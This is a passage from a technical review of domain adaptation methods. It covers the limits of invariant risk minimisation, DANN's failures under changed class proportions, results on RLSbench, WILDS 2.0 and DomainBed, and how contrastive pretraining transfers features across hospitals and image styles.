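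The two results differ because they allow different features. With finitely many inputs, there are only finitely many ways to merge them, and each merge is unlikely to match across two domains by chance. A linear combination of continuous features can be adjusted until it matches, and each extra domain removes only one degree of freedom.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved how many training domains are enough for linear regression. With 100 observed features and a representation that keeps ten dimensions, about 100 suitably varied domains are enough. If 90 of the 100 features are environmental, Rosenfeld and colleagues' model needs at least 91 domains. A slide archive might contain that many hospitals, but hospitals could differ in even more ways than that.

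### Predictors that change away from the training data

When the mixing is non-linear, more domains may not help at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input's environmental features are close to those of any training domain. Everywhere else it uses all the features, as source-only training would.

Almost all the training data lie in the first region, so the predictor looks invariant there. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, one such predictor differs from the ideal stable one on fewer than four training examples in a million. The IRM penalty is therefore tiny, and a developer would need a very large sample to notice the difference.

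Almost all of a new domain's examples can fall in the second region. With five training domains, if the new environmental mean is at least 44 units from each training mean and from each training mean's mirror image, this predictor matches the source-only one on more than 99.9% of the new domain's examples. A typical example lies about ten units from its own domain's mean. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, and the source-only classifier relied on them in every training domain, this predictor's error exceeds 97%.

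The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the objective. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find this predictor, which would require a network to learn a rather contrived boundary. But if training does find the stable predictor, the reason must be some inductive bias of the network or the optimiser, because the IRM objective has nearly the same value for both predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises variation in the loss between domains.

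### How penalties suppress a shortcut

Objectives with the same aim can also act on a network in different ways. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a model in which a feature's coefficient β is the product of two weights, w and θ, as in a very small two-layer network. They compare two kinds of penalty. A quadratic one grows with w², and a quartic one with β², which is a product of four weights. When training settles, the size of the coefficient is

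|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a is the feature's correlation with the label, γ is how much the feature varies between domains, μ is the weight decay, and m is the curvature of the ordinary loss. The strengths of the quadratic and quartic penalties are λ₂ and λ₄.

Take μ = 0.1 and m = 1. Suppose a shortcut has a = 0.8 and γ = 2, and a stable feature has a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

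| Penalty | Shortcut coefficient | Stable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic, λ₂ = 4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Quartic, λ₄ = 4 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The quadratic penalty removes the shortcut once λ₂ reaches 3.15, but it doesn't remove the stable feature until λ₂ reaches 24. The quartic penalty shrinks both but never removes either. Wang and colleagues classify matching feature means as quadratic and matching covariances alone as quartic, so by this account the CORAL loss described earlier would weaken a shortcut without removing it. Their experiments with small networks, including one experiment built from MNIST, support the distinction.

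The gap between 3.15 and 24 exists only because the shortcut varies more between domains, relative to its correlation with the label, than the stable feature does. If every training hospital used the same dye, γ would be close to zero for stain colour, and neither penalty would remove that feature at any useful strength. Wang and colleagues note that a finite number of training domains does not determine the true sensitivities without further assumptions.

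Some objectives are not sensitive enough to the relation between features and labels, even when that relation varies. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, examine an objective that spreads the features of the whole dataset apart while keeping each class compact. In their example, one feature always equals the label, and another differs from it in a small share of training examples.

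If the second feature disagrees with the label in 1% of training examples, a representation that uses only that feature scores 0.137 at one setting of the objective, close to the maximum of 0.144. If the feature disagrees with the label 99% of the time in the target domain, the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%, even though every possible input occurs in both domains. Exact optimisation would choose the stable feature because it scores slightly higher, but the difference in scores approaches zero as the disagreement in training does.

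Zhou and colleagues then add a requirement, modelled on IRM, that the same coding operator be optimal in every training domain. The unstable representation meets this requirement exactly and can still misclassify almost every target example. IRM's own condition is stricter and would rule out the second feature if that feature's rate of disagreement differed between training domains, because P(Y | Z) would then differ too.

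### Adding a few labelled target examples

Requiring invariance can also discard information that would help on the actual target. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss in a linear example. Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄. In the target, both causes and the relation between Y and X₃ shift by an amount t, but the relation between Y and X₄ stays the same. The table gives the average squared error on the target of three predictors trained on unlimited source data.

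| Inputs used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using only the causes is safe but never the best choice here. Adding the stable effect halves the error, and for shifts below about 1.22, using all the variables, including the unstable X₃, is better still.

The example also shows that differences between training domains don't always lead to a rule that works on the target. Suppose two source domains differ only in X₁. The rule that uses all four inputs is then the same in both, so IRM selects it, and its target error grows without limit as t increases. Invariant causal prediction, an older method, keeps only the inputs found in every set that passes the invariance test. Here it keeps only X₁, and the resulting rule also fails on the target because X₂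 shifts.

A few labelled target examples can be enough to choose a predictor. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to choose between two source-trained predictors is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their target errors. With fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error of order Δ. Picking the predictor that does best on the target sample may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². Their procedure needs fewer because it repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and discards those too far from the combination.

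At t = 3 the last two predictors in the table differ by 0.83, so 1/Δ is only 1.2. At t = 1.2 they differ by less than 0.007 and 1/Δ is about 150, but the choice between them then hardly matters. These figures leave out constant factors and a minimum sample size that grows with the number of inputs. The guarantee also assumes linear regression, plenty of source data and at least one candidate with a low target error. If the target sample rules out every candidate, the procedure uses a model trained on the target examples alone.

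## Experiments with altered class proportions and natural shifts

When class proportions differ between domains, perfectly aligned features force a classifier to make errors. The theorems don't establish how much this matters for a trained network, because its features are only partly aligned and it also makes ordinary mistakes. Some experiments change the class proportions of a familiar dataset without altering the images, so that any change in accuracy has a known cause. Benchmarks instead compare methods on data from different hospitals, cameras or artistic styles. They show how often alignment helps, but rarely why it fails, because many things change at once.

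### DANN's accuracy during training

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of datasets chosen from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, which contains digits scanned from US mail. They converted every image to 16 × 16 greyscale so that one small network could process all three datasets. The proportions of each digit differ between these datasets even without deliberate changes.

On all four plotted pairs, target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and have no reason to stop training when target accuracy peaked.

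Zhao and colleagues consider the decline consistent with their lower bound. But the digits also look different in the three datasets, so the decline could have other causes. The plots show source-only accuracy as a horizontal line, so readers can't tell whether it would also have fallen with further training.

They then altered the class proportions. In one experiment, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. In another, they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. If all digits had been equally common beforehand, zeros would make up 0.3/1.3 = 23% of the source in the second experiment and 50% of the target, a gap of 27 percentage points. The first experiment creates the same gap between the digits 0 to 4 and the rest. By the counting argument, if the representations were perfectly aligned, the source and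 target errors would add up to at least 0.27.

Target accuracy again peaked and then declined, and the effect was stronger than on the unaltered datasets. The decline was much larger than the variation between five training runs. This is better evidence for the explanation, because a larger gap in class proportions came with a larger effect. However, removing digits also makes the training set smaller. A comparison run with the same number of images removed evenly from every class could have ruled that out as the cause.

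### Removing digits from the target

Johansson and colleagues ran a cleaner test. Their source was MNIST with all ten digits, and their target was MNIST with more and more digit classes removed. The remaining digits look the same in both domains, so a source-only network has already trained on labeled examples of every kind of target image and needs no adaptation. If DANN does worse than that network, the alignment must be responsible.

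Suppose the target has no images of the digits 0, 1 or 2, which make up about 30% of the source. By the counting argument, a classifier with perfectly aligned features and no source errors would label about 30% of the target images as 0, 1 or 2, and all of those labels would be wrong.

Johansson and colleagues weighted the alignment loss by α and the source loss by 1 − α, up to an overall scale factor. They varied α from 0 (source-only training) through 0.5 (standard DANN) to 0.6. DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more digits.

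In a second version, the target was MNIST-M, whose coloured backgrounds never occur in the source. DANN helped when the class proportions were similar, but its advantage shrank as digit classes were removed from the target, until it did no better than source-only training. Alignment therefore reduced the effect of the backgrounds, but it also did harm that grew with the difference in class proportions.

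To find out what had gone wrong, they froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier to them using target labels. These refitted classifiers were almost as accurate as networks trained entirely on target labels, so the features still contained nearly all the information needed to tell the target digits apart. The original errors arose because some target digits had features that the source-trained classifier associated with different digits. Plots of the features did show the classes less clearly separated when the class proportions differed, but a refitted classifier could evidently still distinguish them.

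The interval example has the same problem. After the shift map, a classifier refitted on target labels would make no mistakes, although λ* is 1. So good accuracy after refitting is not evidence that λ* is small.

### RLSbench

Digits are an easy case, and DANN is only one method. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) varied class proportions on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The tasks include finding tumours in Camelyon17 patches, identifying land use from satellite photographs and predicting hospital readmissions. In this setting, called relaxed label shift, class proportions can change by any amount, but the appearance of each class changes only as much as it does between, for example, two hospitals.

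The datasets provide 56 natural pairs of source and target. For each pair, Garg and colleagues resampled the target to change its class proportions at five levels, from no shift to a severe one, with two random draws per level. That produced 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models using 13 adaptation methods. They altered only the target because a developer can often choose the training data but has little control over which cases arrive later. Each class looks the same at every level, so differences between levels can be attributed to class proportions.

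The adaptation methods often beat source-only training when the class proportions changed little or not at all, but when the change was severe, all the popular methods except Noisy Student did worse than source-only training. DANN and CDAN were among those that did worse, as the counting argument would suggest. So were methods that don't try to match feature distributions, such as FixMatch, which trains a network on its own confident predictions for target images, and TENT, which adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its target predictions more confident.

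The counting argument therefore can't explain every failure. Methods that learn from their own predictions, such as CDAN, can also reinforce early mistakes, and a network biased toward the source's class proportions may keep reinforcing that bias.

### Balancing the classes before and after training

Garg and colleagues also tested a correction that works with almost any adaptation method. Before each pass through the data, the procedure uses the current network to label the target examples, then draws equal numbers from each predicted class. It also balances the source classes, using their true labels.

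The earlier classifier finds 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patches. At a hospital B where 900 of 1,000 patches are tumour, it labels 830 patches tumour and 170 healthy. Drawing 500 patches from each group gives a sample that is about 75% tumour, because more than half of the patches labelled healthy are tumours. This sampling reduces both the gap with a balanced source and the error that perfect alignment would force from 40 percentage points to 25. If the classifier improves to 98% accuracy on each class, the next sample will be about 58% tumour.

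This procedure is circular, like the class weights described earlier. If DANN has already aligned the hospitals perfectly and makes no source errors, drawing equal numbers leaves the sample at 90% tumour.

A network trained on balanced classes will also expect balanced classes when it makes predictions. After training, the procedure therefore estimates the target's true class proportions, multiplies each predicted class probability by the estimated share of that class, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the estimate is 90% tumour, a patch with a predicted tumour probability of 20% now gets

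(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%,

and its label changes from healthy to tumour. Two of the three methods they tried for estimating the proportions assume ordinary label shift. That assumption isn't quite true on these datasets, but the estimates were still good enough to help.

Balancing the training data and reweighting the predictions together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed a lot. When the proportions hadn't changed, the two steps made a difference of less than half a point. Balancing helped every method. Reweighting slightly hurt a few methods when there was little to correct, but helped all of them when the change was severe.

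The experiments also tested the weighted alignment of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which estimates class weights while it trains the features. It improved on plain DANN and CDAN, but often fell below source-only training when class proportions changed severely. The two-step correction brought larger gains. These results don't contradict the theorem behind weighted alignment, which requires each class to stay in its own region of the feature space, but they suggest that the method is less dependable in practice than a developer might expect from its guarantee.

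No method was best on every type of data. After correction, FixMatch had the highest average accuracy on images and CDAN on tables. On text, the best approach was source-only training with reweighted predictions, so adapting the features brought no benefit. When the change in proportions was extreme, a method that takes very little computation became one of the strongest on images once corrected. It only recomputes the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its features, so that they fit the target data.

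These experiments use real datasets but change the class proportions artificially. Garg and colleagues point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus. An experiment that changes only the proportions can measure their effect, but the shift may be easier to correct than a natural one.

### Hospitals and other natural shifts in WILDS 2.0

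In 2021, alignment methods did poorly on WILDS 2.0, a benchmark of natural shifts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) created it in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* by adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. The additions to Camelyon17-wilds include 600,030 patches from the test hospital, which turns the original domain generalisation task into domain adaptation.

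Sagawa and colleagues trained each method on labelled patches from three hospitals and unlabelled patches from the test hospital. They chose the settings using labels from a fifth hospital rather than the test hospital.

They compared alignment with two other uses of unlabelled data. In self-training, a network learns from its own predicted labels. Noisy Student does this in stages. It finishes training a teacher network, then trains a student on the teacher's predictions. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns features from unlabelled images before it sees any tumour labels. SwAV, for example, trains a network to assign altered versions of an image to the same cluster.

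| Method | Accuracy at training hospitals | Accuracy at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| Source-only | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| CORAL | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| DANN | 86.9% | 68.4% |
| Pseudo-Label (self-training) | 91.3% | 67.7% |
| FixMatch (self-training) | 91.3% | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student (self-training) | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| SwAV pretraining | 92.3% | 91.4% |

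DANN's accuracy at the test hospital was nearly 14 percentage points below that of source-only training, and CORAL's was four points below. The standard deviation across training runs was about seven points for source-only training and CORAL and nine for DANN, so CORAL's deficit could be due to chance, but DANN's is less likely to be. DANN also lost almost four points at the training hospitals, so its features had become worse even for the labeled domains.

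The first two rows show the effect of data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each patch and was also used by all the methods below them. Augmentation raised source-only accuracy at the test hospital by 11 points. The alterations include random changes in colour, which resemble differences in staining, so augmentation, like alignment, can make a network less sensitive to colour. With augmentation, the developer decides in advance which changes leave the diagnosis the same, and each altered patch keeps its true label, whereas DANN has to learn from unlabelled data which differences to remove.

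SwAV did best, with almost the same accuracy at the test hospital as at the training hospitals, although its objective doesn't require the hospitals' feature distributions to match.

The benchmark results don't show why DANN failed. Class proportions may have contributed, since half of the labelled patches are tumour by design, but the unlabelled patches need not have the same balance. DANN may also have discarded colour information that matters for diagnosis, or matched tumour patches with healthy ones. Separating these explanations would require varying one factor at a time, as Johansson and colleagues did with the digits.

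The same pattern appeared on the other datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tested alignment:

| Task | Measure | Source-only | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Land use from satellite images | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
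| Activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Neither alignment method beat source-only training on any of six datasets, including Camelyon17-wilds. Some of the differences are too small to matter, and the unlabelled photographs for the camera-trap task came from cameras other than the target ones. But there was plenty of room for improvement on some tasks. On the land-use task, for example, a network that also received the true labels of the "unlabelled" images reached 58.7%.

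A coding error is an unlikely explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, a standard benchmark of objects in different artistic styles. With photographs as the source and sketches as the target, DANN and every other method except CORAL beat source-only training. Success on the kind of shift researchers had developed these methods for did not carry over to hospital slides or molecules. This may be because a photograph and a sketch of the same object share its shape and little else that identifies it. Wu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for DANN's success on MNIST-M, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

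### Unseen domains in DomainBed

Developers can also use alignment methods for domain generalisation by matching features across the labelled training domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing such methods under equal conditions. Its seven image datasets include coloured and rotated digits, camera-trap photographs, and objects in several artistic styles.

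The researchers held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine methods. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose among the 20 resulting networks. The simplest is to measure accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second is to leave out one training domain at a time and measure accuracy on it. The third uses labels from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have. The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets for source-only training, which pools the labelled training domains, and for five of the other methods.

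| Method | Chosen on held-out training images | Chosen on left-out training domains | Chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method in the study beat source-only training by more than one point under any of the procedures for choosing settings. The choice of procedure affected the results more than the choice of method did, and it changed the average for source-only training by five points.

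On the coloured digits, IRM's accuracy depended heavily on how its settings were chosen, which is not visible in the averages. With settings chosen on held-out training images, every method scored about 52%. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for source-only training. IRM can therefore reduce a network's reliance on colour, but on this dataset it did so only when its settings were chosen using labels from the test domain. This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' criticism of the original coloured-digit experiment.

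Earlier papers had reported larger gains from methods designed for new domains, partly because source-only training had often been a weak comparison. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, source-only training beat the best previously published result on all four datasets where they made the comparison. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with the earlier record of 65.5%. They note that some competing methods might also improve with the same techniques, so their results don't refute the earlier work.

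DomainBed provides little evidence about domain adaptation, because the methods it tests receive no data from the test domain. DANN can match the features of hospitals A and C perfectly and still produce very different features at hospital B. The results are evidence against relying on alignment among training domains alone.

### Results from 2026

More recent evidence is more favorable to adaptation, but it doesn't make alignment a safe default. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested ten adaptation methods, including MMD, DANN and CDAN, on detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays and glaucoma in retinal images. Some of the 11 shifts were between hospitals, scanners or groups of patients, and others were between two types of retinal image. The study covers more than 80,000 trained models.

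When target labels were used to choose the model, the best adapted model beat source-only training on all 11 shifts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) averaged 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on labelled target data. The average over the adaptation methods was also above source-only training on ten of the 11 shifts, so the advantage wasn't confined to one method.

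But a developer can't use target labels to pick a model. Xiong and colleagues also tried 13 ways of picking one without those labels, and even with the best method for each shift, the mean was only 78.2%. The table shows how the selection method affects the comparison on one shift, between brain scans from two phases of a long-running Alzheimer's study.

| Method | Chosen with target labels | Chosen by source error |
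|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| MMD | 88.0% | 82.8% |
| DANN | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| CDAN | 89.9% | 81.1% |
| Best of all nine adaptation methods | 93.2% | 84.4% |

Source-only training also benefits from target labels, because they help to choose when to stop training. Comparing an adapted model chosen with target labels against a source-only model chosen without them would therefore exaggerate the value of adaptation. In each column, MMD, DANN and CDAN are all within two points of source-only training, and the standard deviations across repeated splits of the data range from two to eight points.

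The 93.2% in the last row is probably also partly due to luck. It is the highest accuracy among about 1,350 candidate models on a set of only around 100 scans, so one model was likely to do unusually well by chance. Luck should matter less for the chest X-rays, where the test sets are much larger. On one of those shifts, the best model reached 89.7%, compared with 79.1% for the best choice made without target labels.

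Most of the networks in that study were older designs, such as ResNet-50. Other work from 2026 starts with large pretrained models, which changes what alignment has to achieve. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) adapts networks from computer-generated street scenes to real ones, where the task is to label every pixel. It uses DINO, a pretrained image model, to produce a reference feature vector for each class, and aligns the network's features with these vectors. This improved every combination of network and adaptation method in the comparison, but stronger starting methods improved less.

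The choice of pretrained model also affects accuracy on new domains before any adaptation. For a related task, *MC-PanDA++* (2026) compares several pretrained image models across four benchmarks after training on source labels alone. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, had the highest and most consistent accuracy on the new domains. A model pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images was consistently weaker.

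Adaptation is still useful after pretraining, however. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can classify images without further training. A network adapted using CLIP and unlabelled target images was more accurate than CLIP on every task. It also beat a simple average of CLIP's predictions and those of a source-trained network. This supports using unlabelled target data, but not specifically matching source and target features.

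Most methods update the whole network while they align its features, which often makes it difficult to separate the effect of alignment from other changes. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) addresses this problem for sentiment classification by freezing the pretrained language model during adaptation. With small language models, adding a contrastive loss meant to improve the features lowered the accuracy of either DANN or MMD.

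## Pretrained features that transfer without being invariant

A network's features can record which domain an image came from and still let a classifier label target images correctly, as long as the classifier doesn't use that information. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones et al., 2022) shows that a common way of pretraining networks can produce such features. Alignment methods, by contrast, try to remove any difference between source and target features.

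### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining uses labels only in its last step:

1. The developer pools unlabelled images from the source and the target.
2. Random augmentation turns each image into several altered views, for example by changing its colours or by cropping it to as little as 8% of its area.
3. The network learns to give two views of the same image (a positive pair) similar features, and views of randomly chosen images different features.
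4. The developer trains a classifier on these features with source labels, often updating the network at the same time.

The pretraining objective contains no domain head and no distance between domains. For their theory, Shen and colleagues use a version called the spectral contrastive loss,

−2 E[g(x)·g(x⁺)] + E[(g(x)·g(x′))²],

where x and x⁺ are a positive pair, x′ is an independent random image, and the dot is the inner product of two feature vectors. The first term rewards similar features for positive pairs, and the second penalises similarity between random images. This version is convenient because the best features can be calculated exactly. They come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that lists how often each two images form a positive pair.

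### Two sketches and two photographs

In a small example, the labelled source contains a sketch of a clock and a sketch of a butterfly, and the unlabelled target contains a photograph of a clock and a photograph of a butterfly. Augmentation can make these images harder to tell apart, because a colour change can make a photograph look like a sketch, and a small crop can hide which object an image shows.

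Suppose one view in a positive pair looks like the clock sketch. The other view then looks like

- the clock sketch with probability ρ = 0.50,
- the butterfly sketch (other class, same domain) with probability β = 0.25,
- the clock photograph (same class, other domain) with probability α = 0.15,
- the butterfly photograph (other class, other domain) with probability γ = 0.10.

The same four probabilities apply whichever image we start from. (The letters α and β have nothing to do with their earlier uses.) The resulting matrix has four eigenvectors, which assign these values to the images:

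| Eigenvector | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ = 1.00 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ = 0.50 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ = 0.30 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β = 0.20 |

A network with three features keeps the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, and drops the mixed eigenvector. The constant feature is the same for every image, so images differ only in their domain coordinate, which is ±0.71, and their class coordinate, which is ±0.55. For example, the clock sketch is at (0.71, 0.55) and the clock photograph is at (−0.71, 0.55).

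The two sketches differ only in their class coordinate, so the maximum-margin classifier uses only that coordinate and labels both photographs correctly. Yet the domain coordinate separates sketches from photographs perfectly. For linear classifiers on these features, half the HΔH-divergence is 1, so the classical bound allows a target error of 1 when the actual error is 0. The bound must hold for every linear classifier that fits the sketches, including some with a tilted boundary that mislabel one of the photographs.

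The example works because the mixed eigenvalue is the smallest. The class eigenvalue exceeds it by 2(α − γ) and the domain eigenvalue exceeds it by 2(β − γ), so α and β must both be larger than γ. This means that augmentation must be more likely to change only the class than to change both class and domain, and also more likely to change only the domain than to change both. Shen and colleagues also require ρ to be the largest of the four parameters.

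If we swap the probabilities α and γ, so that α = 0.10 and γ = 0.15, the class eigenvalue falls to 0.20 and the mixed eigenvalue rises to 0.30. The network now keeps the mixed coordinate, which groups the clock sketch with the butterfly photograph. A classifier trained on the sketches still labels them correctly but mislabels both photographs.

A developer cannot use the unlabelled images to tell the two cases apart, because swapping α and γ is the same as exchanging the names of the two photographs. The shift and the flip in the interval example were indistinguishable for the same reason.

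### What the choice of augmentation assumes

The earlier example of two hospitals with swapped colours shows how a developer can use their knowledge. Shape determines the diagnosis at both hospitals, but tumour patches are dark and healthy ones pale at A, and the colours are reversed at B.

Suppose augmentation changes a patch's colour 30% of the time and its shape 10% of the time, independently. The same calculation gives a shape feature of ±0.8 and a colour feature of ±0.4. Tumour patches from A lie at (0.8, 0.4) and healthy ones at (−0.8, −0.4), so the widest-margin classifier weights shape by 0.8 and colour by 0.4. A tumour patch from B lies at (0.8, −0.4) and scores 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. The score is positive, so the patch is classified correctly.

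If augmentation instead changes shape 30% of the time and colour 10% of the time, the two features swap sizes. The same tumour patch then scores 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48, and the classifier is wrong about every patch at B. By altering colour more often than shape, the developer assumes that shape matters more for the diagnosis, without any evidence for this in the unlabelled patches.

In the successful version of this example, β is smaller than γ, so the condition on β isn't always needed. Shen and colleagues cite later work that proves transfer in a more general setting and requires only that α exceed γ.

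Their theorem extends the four-image example to any number of classes, with n images of each class in each domain. It models the connections as a random graph where two images are linked with probability ρ, α, β or γ, depending on whether they share a class, a domain, both or neither. If the condition holds and n is large enough, the bound on target error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and also as the gap between γ and the smaller of α and β widens. They also prove that a linear classifier can identify the domain with an error that shrinks at the same rate in n. In this model, the features therefore become easier to separate by domain as the target error falls.

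They also construct a case where augmenting labelled source images can't produce some of the target images. Contrastive pretraining still classifies the whole target correctly, because other unlabelled images connect those target images to the source, much like the chains in relaxed alignment. Source-only training and DANN each have an optimal solution that misclassifies a third of the target, though training may not find it.

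### Tests of the theory

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on four image tasks. The DomainNet figure below is an average over 12 pairs of domains. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the two domains contain different subtypes of each class. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are older collections of small photographs. All the methods in the table used the same strong augmentation.

| Task | Source-only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
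|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

The 20-point lead over DANN in the last row was obtained with a public network already pretrained on CIFAR images, and an adaptation method called DIRT-T had earlier reached 75.3% on that task. On DomainNet, part of DANN's accuracy comes from stronger augmentation. With its usual, weaker augmentation, it reached only 38.4%.

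One way to measure how much features differ between two domains is to train a classifier on them to tell apart images of the same class from each domain. On DomainNet, these classifiers had an error of about 8% on features from SwAV, a contrastive method, and 14% on DANN features. Telling two classes apart within one domain was about as easy with the SwAV features, with an error of 7%.

DANN's features were therefore also far from invariant within a class. An error of 14% corresponds to a proxy distance of 1.45, compared with 1.70 for SwAV and a maximum of 2. Matching features across domains therefore can't explain DANN's accuracy on DomainNet.

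The theory also predicts that class and domain lie along separate directions. Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SwAV features and compared their weights. The average cosine between a class direction and the domain direction was below 0.02, so the two were almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions also typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The comparison between source and target directions for the same class is more informative. Their cosine was 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17, which is much higher than chance but far below the 1 that identical directions would have.

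They then estimated the connection strengths by measuring how often a classifier confuses augmented images from two groups. On DomainNet, it confused images of the same class from different domains (α) 27% of the time and images that differed in both class and domain (γ) 25% of the time, so the condition α > γ held narrowly. The gap was wider on Living-17, at 37% and 20%.

Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, they fitted the formula

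target accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^w₁ × (β/γ)^w₂

to the improvement over the worst source for each target. The fit explained 78% of the variation (R² = 0.78), with weights of 14.9 for α/γ and 2.7 for β/γ. For two other contrastive methods R² was 0.79 and 0.60, while for the methods without contrastive pretraining it averaged 0.21. With two fitted weights and only 12 pairs, these figures are suggestive at best.

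An intervention on the pretraining data gives better evidence. On Living-17, Shen and colleagues pretrained only on images whose domain a classifier could identify most easily, which are least likely to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

The theory does not imply that contrastive pretraining always works. The method did badly on the camera-trap photographs in WILDS, and Shen and colleagues suggest that connectivity might explain this but did not test the idea.

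### Large models that still encode the domain

Today's large pretrained models are usually trained on far more varied data than one source and one target domain, but their features still separate domains easily. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026) measured this in *PAS*, which proposes a score for choosing a source domain and a pretrained model. On Office-31, the proxy distance in the features of several image models was 2.00, the maximum, for every pair of domains. Adaptation methods that started from one of these models, Swin-Base, still reached average accuracies of 86% to 100%.

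The distance also hardly predicted accuracy after adaptation, with a correlation of 0.04 over four benchmarks. One reason is that the distance is the same in both directions, but accuracy isn't. With a small vision transformer, average accuracy was 98.6% from Amazon product pictures to digital SLR photographs and 83.5% the other way. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with a score based on how much closer each target image is to its nearest source class than to the next nearest. The results show that domains can start out perfectly separable and still allow high accuracy. They don't show that alignment was useless, because Diniz and colleagues measured the features before adaptation, which may have brought the domains closer together.

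In pathology, features can reveal which medical centre an image patch came from, and this information can contribute to errors. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* classified cancer types by nearest neighbours, giving each patch the most common label among the labelled patches with the most similar features. When a patch got the wrong label, the neighbours responsible came from its own medical centre far more often than the 20% expected by chance. For the model Phikon-v2, the share was above 95% among the closest neighbours.

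The four-image example has the same weakness. The clock photograph is 1.41 units from the clock sketch but only 1.10 from the butterfly photograph, so a nearest-neighbour rule with labels for the other three images would classify it as a butterfly. The rule makes this error because it counts the domain coordinate, which a linear classifier can ignore. Whether features that encode the hospital do harm therefore depends partly on the classifier.

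Adversarial training can remove the hospital signal from pretrained features. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, froze 11 pretrained models and trained a small DANN-style network on top of each, using breast cancer patches from four hospitals. For one of the models, UNI2-H, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, while accuracy at telling two types of cancer apart stayed at 92%. Across all 11 models, that accuracy changed by at most three points.

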